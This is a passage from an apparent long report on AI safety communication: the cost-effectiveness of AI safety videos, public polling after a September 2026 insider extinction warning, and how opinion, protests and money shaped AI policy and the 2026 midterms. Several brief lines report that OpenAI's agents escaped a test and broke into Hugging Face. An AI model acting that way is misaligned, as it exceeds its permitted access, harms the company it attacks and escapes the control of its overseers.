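| Half | 684 | 342 | 114 |

The same film could therefore rank above every channel in the earlier table or level with Rational Animations, even before any judgement of quality. Shepherd could settle both questions in a few minutes by sharing her accounts and YouTube statistics.

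A channel's measured cost-effectiveness also depends on the date. When Abramovitch and Chen published, AI in Context's film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, had about 4.5 million views. Chana Messinger, in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), reported 8.9 million views by December and 1.4 million hours of viewing, for a total cost of about $160,000, or 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, up from 340. 80,000 Hours, which makes the channel, later said the film had passed 10 million views. Old videos keep gaining viewers at almost no cost, so a ranking on any one date favours channels whose best work has been out for longer.

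### Short clips, long videos and paid views

Jeff Kaufman, another reader, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Under the formula, the hour-long video scores higher, with 240 million viewer-minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch was unsure which of the two was better, but would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That makes one person watching for an hour worth roughly 20 people watching for two minutes, compared with 30 under the formula. Abramovitch thought the difference small enough to ignore.

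Dickens thought it was large, because the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. When Dickens ranked channels by views per dollar, the TikTok clips came first by a factor of six. They had ranked last in Abramovitch and Chen's original figures. The finding that short clips are poor value therefore came partly from a data error and partly from counting minutes rather than views.

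Abramovitch asked whether anyone had ever taken action because of a video lasting a minute or less. A reader answered that hardly anyone acts on a long video either, and that a short one at least leads the platform to show the viewer more on the same subject. Spartz, of AI Species, estimated that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than of a long video, because makers of short clips have little influence over what their audiences do. This supports Abramovitch, but sponsors pay for sales, and someone might still first learn about a risk from a clip that sells nothing. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines were enough to raise concern, at least for a few minutes.

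Creators can also buy views through adverts. Suppose a channel pays 3 cents per view and the average paid viewer stays for 15 seconds. It gets about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar whether it buys a thousand views or a million, so the result depends almost entirely on the price of adverts, not on the video. Some of the ranked podcasts had very few likes, which led Trazzi to suspect that they had bought many of their views. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a like-to-view rate of 0.25%, compared with about 4% for the *AI 2027* film.

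Abramovitch replied that the costs already include advertising, and that there is nothing wrong with paying to reach someone who would otherwise have missed a video. This addresses the money but not Nanda's objection, which Chen accepted, that people who never chose to watch are probably less interested. The simplest remedy would be to report paid and unpaid views separately.

### Counting actions instead

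Trazzi's main complaint is that the formula measures the wrong thing. Abramovitch had said that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments. Trazzi argues in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that, if so, funders should count how many viewers act.

The best example is Siliconversations, a channel missing from the original list. In May 2025 it published a video explaining that viewers could email their political representatives about AI in 17 seconds, using a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views but, according to Trazzi, produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views. Trazzi thinks this is because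 Siliconversations devoted the whole video to the request, while other creators discuss AI risk in general and leave a link in the description.

Trazzi would therefore drop video length and the share watched from the formula. The new version would multiply views by the three existing quality weights, successful actions per view, and two new weights for neglectedness and originality. Counting actions is an improvement because other people can check the count. The new weights make the formula worse because they add two more subjective judgements to the three it already had.

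An action count also favours videos that ask for something easy. It includes a person as soon as they send a 17-second email, but never includes a student who watches Miles at 16 and becomes a safety researcher at 25. Trazzi recognises this and suggests comparing only videos with the same purpose. Chen had listed three purposes: introducing people to the subject, persuading them to act, and informing people who already work on it. Trazzi's suggestion is sensible, but a funder with one budget still has to decide how much to give to each purpose.

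Messinger wrote in December 2025 that her team at 80,000 Hours did not know who was watching its films or whether they changed anyone's behaviour. She thought an hour of viewing could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. Asked what the films were meant to achieve, she replied in January 2026 that the team had no final measure yet and did not know how much impact it was having.

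### An attempt to calibrate the scores

A third-year economics student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to replace some of the guesswork with data. The student asked for $14,800 on Manifund, most of it for eight watch parties. At each one, ten people would watch AI safety videos for 90 minutes while the organisers recorded what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three paid raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos for accuracy and depth of reflection, and four experts would check the scoring rules. The student would then use the results to adjust Abramovitch and Chen's formula, and publish the data.

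The raters are the strongest part of the plan. If three people who work separately give a video similar scores for accuracy, a funder has more reason to trust those scores than one person's opinion. The watch parties are less promising. Each would have ten people, so one session could reliably detect only a change of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, assuming that answers before and after correlate at 0.7. That is several times the effect found in most of the randomised experiments on AI messages. People who accept an invitation to watch AI safety videos in Berkeley also differ from most of YouTube's audience. The parties would cost about $137 per person, which is more than Wilson paid in total to have 80 people read a short text online.

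The project raised $6,060, about two-fifths of the amount requested, according to the student's profile on Manifund. By January 2026 the student had moved on to research on AI governance. No results appear to have been published.

### From minutes to changed views

A funder who wants to know how many minds a video changed needs a different calculation:

people with a lasting change of view per dollar = separate people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts / cost

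Suppose two videos cost $100,000 each and both reach a million people. Viewers watch the first for 20 minutes, but most of them already worry about AI, so it raises the share who are concerned by only one percentage point. Viewers watch the second for five minutes, and it raises concern by three points because they are new to the subject. The first video gets four times as many viewer-minutes per dollar. But if 40% of each effect lasts, it changes 4,000 minds at $25 each, while the second changes 12,000 at about $8 each.

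The Existential Risk Observatory has tried something close to this. Its founder combined the audience figures for its media work with the 22% of survey respondents it counted as having lastingly changed their minds, and estimated that the work had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. That estimate is probably much too high, because the audience figures come mostly from newspapers' circulation, which includes people who never opened the article, and the survey measure can count careless answers as changes of mind.

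For a better estimate, creators would have to share how many separate people watched, how many were new to the channel, how many came through adverts, and when viewers stopped watching. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos subscribe to most of the channels, so adding up the channels' audiences would count many people several times.

The effect has to be measured in a randomised experiment. Paying a panel to watch a video is far cheaper than advertising it in some randomly chosen towns and then polling every town. People in the towns would watch in the normal way, but if 5% of a town watches and concern rises by four points among those who do, the town's average rises by only 0.2 points, and detecting that would take nearly a million interviews in each group. A panel experiment needs about 2,450 people per group to detect the same four-point rise. Researchers should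 let participants stop watching whenever they like, as they could at home, and question them again a month later.

Even perfect data on past videos would not reliably predict how the next one will perform. 80,000 Hours expected its first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The channel's second film cost slightly more and got about 145 viewer-minutes per dollar, little more than a quarter of the first film's figure. Funders would also need records from channels that failed, because looking only at well-known channels makes video seem a safer investment than it is.

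## What the warnings of September 2026 did to public opinion

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Within two days the post had more than 150 million views. At 3 cents a view, that many would have cost a charity $4.5 million. Pollsters then asked Americans about AI at least six times in a month, sometimes repeating questions from before the post. Though unplanned, these weeks are the nearest thing to a field test of an extinction warning from an insider.

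### What Coxon wrote

According to Coxon, AI developers sincerely think that the technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Coxon also insisted in the post that it was not a marketing stunt, which some people had suspected the 2023 extinction statement of being.

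There was some evidence that Coxon was sincere. He left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

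Earlier resignations had reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Leike's post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's announcement that he was leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that the world was in peril, got about a million views in 48 hours. Lichtenberg also treats the views of Coxon's post as more than 100 million accounts, which is too high because a view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.

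### Why this warning spread

Commentators offered several explanations. One was that colleagues backed Coxon at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Politicians from both American parties also reacted within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development.

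Other explanations concern the audience. Forlini points to the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI going out of control. Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. Polls in February and March 2026 had shown opinion turning against them, and by September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing.

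Luck may also explain why Coxon's warning reached so many people. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not the evidence has changed. A small early advantage, such as a repost from a large account, can start one. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

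These explanations are hard to separate because there is only one success to compare with a handful of failures, and almost any difference between them will fit. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and still reached only a million views, which also counts against the data-centre explanation. Cruz, and perhaps Hubinger, may have spoken up because the post was already spreading. Campaigners who want to repeat Coxon's success can arrange for respected colleagues to support a whistleblower quickly, but they can't control the luck involved.

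The spread of Coxon's post is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes most people turn away. Coxon put extinction first, said little about jobs or children, and got more attention than any earlier resignation. But people who shared the post to mock it also added to its view count, and view counts don't measure what anyone believed afterwards.

### What people told pollsters

The first and most quoted poll, by Politico and the research firm Public First, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% that was quoted around the world. Adding only the first two would have given a less dramatic headline figure of 37%.

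Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. According to a Ukrainian account, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% in every country saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain, a somewhat smaller share than in the United States.

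Quinnipiac University asked about concern instead of likelihood. It interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question is ambiguous, because a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may still say it is concerning, given how terrible it would be. The combined 73% is therefore not necessarily a stronger endorsement of Coxon than Politico's 63%.

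Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Even after weeks of news about AI agents that had escaped their makers' control, the field's central worry was apparently not most people's main one. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. It also found optimism about AI's contribution to science.

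By early October, the public rated keeping AI under human control about as important a goal for government as protecting workers. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults called each goal extremely or very important. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the poll does not show which they would choose if they had to, but it gives little support to the idea that the public cares about jobs but not about human control of AI.

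### Pause, slow down or stop

Most of the polls also asked about the pace of AI development, and the results depended heavily on the choices offered.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be good 55%, bad 13% |
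| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, adults | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Quinnipiac's option of stopping AI development until somebody can evaluate its safety is much the same as Politico's option of a pause, but only 30% chose to stop, while 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down, whereas Politico's main alternative was to carry on. Many of the people who told Politico they wanted a pause would probably have accepted a slowdown. The CBS poll supports this, since it found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico's option also said that AI was already advanced enough, which could attract people who are tired of new products but don't particularly fear extinction.

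A campaign for a complete halt should therefore be careful about claiming that half the public supports it. Support for slower development looks much more solid, because it appears under every wording of the question.

### The same question before and after

None of these figures shows that Coxon changed anybody's mind. Showing that would require at least a poll that repeats a question asked before 8 September. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of voters in early June thought extinction from AI was likely. The gap between that figure and Politico's 63% is not evidence that fear more than doubled, because "likely" is a much stronger answer than "a moderate risk", and Jain's poll covered only registered voters.

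Few questions allow a fair comparison.

| Question | Before | After | Change that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (20 September) | About 4 points |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (late September) | About 5 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could endanger humankind's future | 58% of adults (August 2025) | About 62% of voters (early October) | Different populations |

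The Straits Times reported that the 39% was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But if the August poll had a similar margin of error, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Quinnipiac's figure fell slightly over a longer period.

The four-point rise in the last row may not mean that belief in the danger grew, because the two polls covered different groups. In August 2025 Ipsos (2025) asked 4,446 adults whether AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind", and 58% agreed. Only 75% of that sample said they were registered to vote at their current address, whereas the October figure of 62% is for voters. If 62% of registered voters had already agreed in 2025, only 46% of everybody else would have had to agree to produce the overall 58%. That is quite possible, because in the 2025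 figures people who identified as Democrats, Republicans or independents agreed more often than the remaining respondents, who were also less likely to be registered.

Reuters seems to have compared voters in October 2026 with voters in August 2025. On another question, about using AI to choose military targets, its October story gives the August 2025 result as 49%, while the Ipsos table for all adults gives 48%. A one-point gap is weak evidence, but if it comes from leaving out non-voters, belief that AI could endanger humankind was roughly the same in October 2026 as 14 months earlier. Opinion could still have dipped and recovered in between.

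YouGov's reports suggest more movement in public opinion. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same warnings in Britain. But no published result isolates a large jump in belief between the days just before and just after Coxon's post.

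### Why the averages moved so little

One reading is that attention increased while belief had little room to rise. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll provides some evidence of attention, since 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Nobody had asked that question before, so there is no earlier figure to compare, and some people will claim to have followed any story a pollster mentions. But even a much lower figure would be large for an argument about AI safety.

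The argument that opinion had little room to move is less convincing. It applies to broad questions about concern, since 80% of Americans had already told Quinnipiac in March that AI concerned them. It applies poorly to the question Reuters/Ipsos repeated about AI's impact on society. Only 11% called that impact positive in September, and about half were unsure or did not answer. Most of those people evidently did not move to "negative" after hearing that AI might kill them, although they could have.

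Belief may instead have become stronger without spreading to more people. In August 2025, only 24% strongly agreed that AI could risk humankind's future, and another 34% somewhat agreed. If a tenth of the public had since moved from "somewhat" to "strongly", the total would still be 58%. YouGov's September question might show such a shift because it separates people who call AI's risks very serious from the rest. Pollsters could easily check by publishing the strong and weak answers side by side for both dates. For a campaign that depends on a committed minority, that shift would matter more than a rise of a few points in the total.

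The warnings may instead have changed what people wanted done, or how important they thought AI was, without changing their beliefs. The 55% who welcomed a slowdown and the 86% who told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards are consistent with this, but neither question has a comparable result from the summer. Demand for rules was also high long before Coxon resigned. In August 2025, 68% of adults wanted government to regulate AI for public safety, and 70% opposed loosening restrictions on it.

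The share of voters who rank AI as a top issue had far more room to rise. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. If the September warnings had a lasting effect, pollsters should look for it here first. None of the polls in the tables asked people to rank AI against prices, immigration or health care, so this interpretation remains a guess.

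The best-supported explanation is that the polls are too imprecise. With margins of error of 3 points each, two polls have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is about six points or more. Suppose the warnings raised concern by 6.7 points among the 69% who followed the news, as much as a pessimistic statement about jobs raised demand for political intervention in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. Concern among the whole public would then rise by 4.6 points, and the two polls would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting a true three-point rise would take about 4,100 people in each poll, even with simple random sampling.

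Averages can also hide differences between political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The two polls were three years apart, so most of the rise may have come before Coxon's post. Democrats were also more worried than Republicans. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious.

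In Politico's poll, however, 17% of people on the left and 17% on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They differed more over the remedy. A pause appealed to 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right, and nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should stay ahead in AI even at some risk. Republicans who accept the warning may still reject the remedy most campaigners want.

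### Other events in the same weeks

Even a clear jump in the polls would not have shown that Coxon caused it, because so much else was happening:

- Over the summer OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.
- In the week of Coxon's post, Jakub Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, published his own worries about humanity's future.
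- Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that companies should pace development. Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of questions about safety, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the poll.
- Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and Donald Trump rejected the idea. On 19 September Trump announced plans for an "AI force".
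- Data centres were an issue in campaigns for the November midterm elections.

Some of these events may themselves be effects of the warning. Blaze Media reports that the statements from Anthropic's current and former staff prompted Amodei's call. If so, Coxon indirectly helped persuade the people whom Amodei persuaded. If Amodei would have published anyway, his call is a rival explanation for any change in public opinion. A poll of the public cannot distinguish these cases, because the answer depends on what Amodei would have done without the staff statements.

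Comparing people who did and did not follow the news would not solve the problem either. People who follow stories about AI probably differ from those who don't in age, education and politics, and many of them were already worried.

Better designs exist, and some may still be possible. If any pollster was interviewing people around 8 September, it could compare people who answered on the 7th with those who answered on the 9th, when hardly anything else had changed. It would need to check that the two groups were alike, because people who answer a survey on its first day often differ from those who need reminding. Researchers could also re-interview people they surveyed during the summer, such as the Annenberg centre's panel. Comparing countries would help if the warning received heavy coverage in one and little in another, but Politico's six-country poll has no earlier wave for comparison.

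### A warning without instructions

Forlini mainly criticises Coxon for frightening the public without telling people what to do. In his post, Coxon proposed no law and named no project that a government could halt. His main request was for fellow researchers to call for different conditions in their laboratories. A colleague of Forlini's who covers arts and culture asked what she should do about the coming AI apocalypse, and Forlini could find no answer in the post.

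The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz went further and accused Coxon of "vagueposting", which means alarming people with hints. Lorenz expected the resulting fear to produce bad policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected that Coxon had not disclosed any hidden wrongdoing at either company. Coxon's interview with Axios partly supports Krietzberg's objection, because Coxon said there that he was worried about what competition would lead to.

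Johanna's experiment is some evidence for the criticism, since the hopeful article raised support for regulation at least as much as the frightening one. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that AI would keep evolving and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He may have felt that way before September, but a warning that includes no request gives someone like him no reason to think otherwise.

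Coxon can reasonably be defended for not making a detailed proposal. A researcher who has just resigned may have no special knowledge of legislation, and a detailed proposal would have given opponents something to attack. Forlini accepts that a post with so little detail may make it easier for other insiders to speak without feeling that they must prove everything. Advocacy groups can make a specific request instead, if they have one ready. After reading the post, some people on social media told others to call their legislators, which is easier to organise before a warning spreads than two days after it starts to spread.

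People who aren't asked to take political action may do something private instead. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said the warnings had led them to use AI less or, in fewer cases, to give it up. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. These figures are doubtful because people are poor judges of why they changed. They may have cut back for other reasons, or may not have cut back at all. Records from AI companies would settle the matter. If the change is real, it is a kind of action that puts no pressure on a government.

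### Whether the attention lasted

The polls described here all came out within about a month of Coxon's post, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of their questions from November or early December. So opinion in October may have been at a peak, at a new normal, or still rising. Much of any effect may have faded since, as effects did in the persuasion experiments, though in this case senators and company heads had taken up the message.

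Reuters/Ipsos is in the best position to find out whether the warnings changed public opinion, because it has asked about AI's impact on society since March. Several more polls would show whether September's 39% was the start of a rise or normal variation. Repeating Jain's question about top issues would be just as useful, and a sample of about 3,000 registered voters would be enough to detect a rise from 6% to 9%.

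## Whether changed opinion leads to action and policy

In autumn 2026 most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but majority support does not guarantee legislation. Political scientists have studied for decades how often governments do what the public wants, and they disagree, partly because they count different things.

### How far policy follows opinion

The case for public campaigns is that elected politicians respond to public opinion. Reviews of published studies have generally found that opinion has a substantial effect on policy, even after allowing for interest groups and parties, and that the effect is stronger on issues voters care about. Trippenbach and colleagues build on this research and add that nearly 300 American interest groups have been credited with a policy change since 1945, though that count leaves out the groups that tried and failed.

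Many of these studies start from opinion polls, and pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. Suppose Congress considers 100 proposals, pollsters ask about ten, and the majority gets its way on seven. A researcher who starts from the polls would find that the majority gets its way 70% of the time, but would know nothing about the other 90 proposals. *Democracy's Denominator* starts instead from hundreds of issues on the American policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, and finds little or no relationship between opinion and outcomes.

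*American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (Burstein, 2014) was the first study of a random sample of policy proposals. It found that the public could get what it wanted, but mainly on the few issues that attracted its attention. Lobbies did not necessarily win on the other issues, because most proposals attracted too little political activity of any kind to matter. This is the best support for treating salience, the attention the public gives an issue, as the condition for public influence. A campaign that raises concern without raising salience may therefore have no effect on Congress.

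Burstein's later synthesis, *The Determinants of Public Policy* (2020), is less encouraging about political causes in general. It found that the factors researchers expected to influence policy had no effect more than half the time. Factors that gave policymakers the most information about what the public wanted had more influence than others. If that holds for AI, a legislator may respond more to a poll of the district or many letters from constituents than to a film with millions of views.

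The best-known evidence against relying on the public comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In 2014 they analysed 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans between 1981 and 2002. For each question they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded where major interest groups stood and whether the government made the change within four years.

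When Gilens and Page considered the views of affluent people, middle-income people and interest groups together, those of affluent people and interest groups predicted whether policy changed, while those of middle-income people had almost no influence of their own. A proposed change became policy about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

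Middle-income Americans still often got what they wanted, because they usually agreed with richer ones. This makes it hard to tell whose opinion influenced policy. Critics who reanalysed the data found that the two groups disagreed on only about a tenth of the questions, and that each got its way on roughly half of those. The main analysis also did not separate prominent issues from obscure ones, so it cannot show what happens once the public starts to rank an issue highly.

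Trippenbach and colleagues report that optimism about AI is concentrated among men and better-off people, while people on lower incomes worry more. If Gilens and Page are right, the people who worry most about AI would have the least influence on policy. Richer people who worry about AI, such as Seismic's World Guardians, would then be disproportionately useful to a campaign.

### What protests achieve

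Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies social movements, found moderate evidence in its *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* that protest affects public opinion and voting. Protest's effects on policy were more mixed and depended heavily on context, such as political structures and existing opinion. In its 2022 summary, the organisation estimated shifts of 2% to 10% in opinion and roughly 1 to 6 percentage points in voting.

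The researchers deliberately chose unusually influential movements for these figures, mostly ones with at least 1,000 active participants, and said that most protest movements achieve little. One reader of the summary also found its conclusions overconfident, because the review judged the strength of evidence partly by how many studies supported a claim.

In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) checked the review against the strongest studies available. Researchers cannot randomly assign protests to towns, but unexpected rain has a similar effect because it keeps people at home. They can therefore compare later votes in places where it unexpectedly rained on the day of a protest with votes in places that stayed dry. Rain during the American Tea Party protests of 2009 cut the Republican vote at a later election by about one percentage point. Each protester seems to have added about 12.6 Republican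 votes, apparently by raising turnout rather than by changing minds.

The same method failed for the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Rain in six of nine periods without protests also appeared to predict the vote, so Dickens left that study out of the combined estimate. Dickens, who disclosed having donated to PauseAI US, concluded that protests very probably work in some contexts and that the 2022 review had overstated some of its evidence.

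A broader study, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Pons and Gethin, 2024), is less favourable. It identified 14 movements from 2017 to 2022 in a database of almost all American protests, and tracked online interest, policy views and voting intentions before and after each movement began. The protests produced a great deal of internet activity, but only Black Lives Matter, after the death of George Floyd, clearly shifted opinion and votes. One in 14 is about 7%, but with so few movements the underlying rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about a third.

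These results are a poor guide to what AI protests could achieve, partly because AI protests have been so small. PauseAI's largest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. At 12.6 votes per protester, it would have added fewer than 4,000 votes across Britain, and only if the protesters had a party to support, as the Tea Party's did. A planned march on Washington had attracted a little over 1,000 commitments when *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* appeared. *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes the movement as small, concentrated in richer countries and divided between nearer harms and extinction.

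Social Change Lab has since tested which of these subjects makes people willing to act. In March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. Extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The random assignment makes this better evidence for opening with nearer harms than Seismic's MaxDiff test. But the experiment measured willingness rather than action, and few of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition did so.

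### State laws and Congress

American states are the obvious place to look for effects on policy because several have passed AI laws. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024, and California and New York passed laws on advanced AI in 2025. Coxon's warning and the anger about data centres that polls recorded in 2026 came too late to have influenced any of these laws.

Earlier communication may have helped. The open letters of 2023 made the subject respectable, and sponsors could cite polls to tell colleagues that voters wanted rules. But each law also had a determined legislator behind it, Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York. Also, the technology industry's main election fund did not yet exist when Colorado acted. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know when undecided legislators made up their minds and what had reached them by then,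 such as letters, briefings or local news coverage.

Campaigners can easily claim credit for a policy that passed before the events they say led to it. Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit misidentified by facial recognition, became a rallying point for activists who forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

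Congress had done much less. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no federal AI law by 30 October 2026, even though Donald Trump had held a summit with leaders of AI companies a month earlier. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence. Burstein's work would predict the lack of a law if voters opposed this but ranked other issues higher. But 30 October was only seven weeks after Coxon's post and fell in an election season, so the new Congress will be a fairer test.

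### The midterm elections of November 2026

The midterms were the first American elections in which AI policy attracted large sums of money. Most of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Public First, which is unrelated to the polling company of that name, wants stricter regulation and has funding from Anthropic. It spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Of the 48 candidates it backed, 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported these figures in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

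Success rates of 59% and 85% are almost no evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Competitive races are more informative, but there were few of them. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, whose main super PAC alone spent $166 million, so these losses are weak evidence about AI.

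Two elections are often cited to support opposite conclusions. In June, Bores lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, compared with the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him. In November, Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) calls her race the AI groups' largest bet of the general election. Neither result alone can show how much the money or the issue of AI mattered.

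*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on unease about data centres and won. The strongest rival explanation is that Democrats did well almost everywhere in November. The article also reports that national conditions were strongly against Republicans, so candidates who attacked data centres would probably have gained votes whatever they said about AI.

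In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This is a looser measure than salience, and it combines two subjects. A voter who blames data centres for a high electricity bill may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes AI's influence on key races to opposition to data centres.

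Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing how votes changed in districts with a disputed data centre and in similar districts without one. They could make the same comparison for districts where campaigners ran advertisements about AI safety. Neither comparison would show whether the winners will vote for safety laws, but Rutinel and Wiener, who both won House seats with Public First's help, have already written some.

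### Rousing the public or briefing policymakers

People in AI safety have often influenced governments without the public's help. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. These came when few voters ranked AI highly among their concerns. That fits Burstein's picture of Congress, in which most proposals attract so little activity that a few well-informed people might make a difference.

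Later officials can quietly remove policies that insiders won without public attention. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay parts of its AI law. Advocates of public campaigns argue that governments would find it harder to abandon rules that voters cared about. They also doubt that experts can outlast a well-funded industry through private persuasion alone. Both arguments are plausible, but no AI law has yet had strong enough public backing to test them.

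Opponents of a mass movement worry about who would join it. The policy writer Anton Leicht wrote in 2025 that such a movement would probably come to be dominated by simplistic slogans and push unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that safety researchers and other critics of AI struggle to agree on issues such as data centres' water use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replied that technical people underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects.

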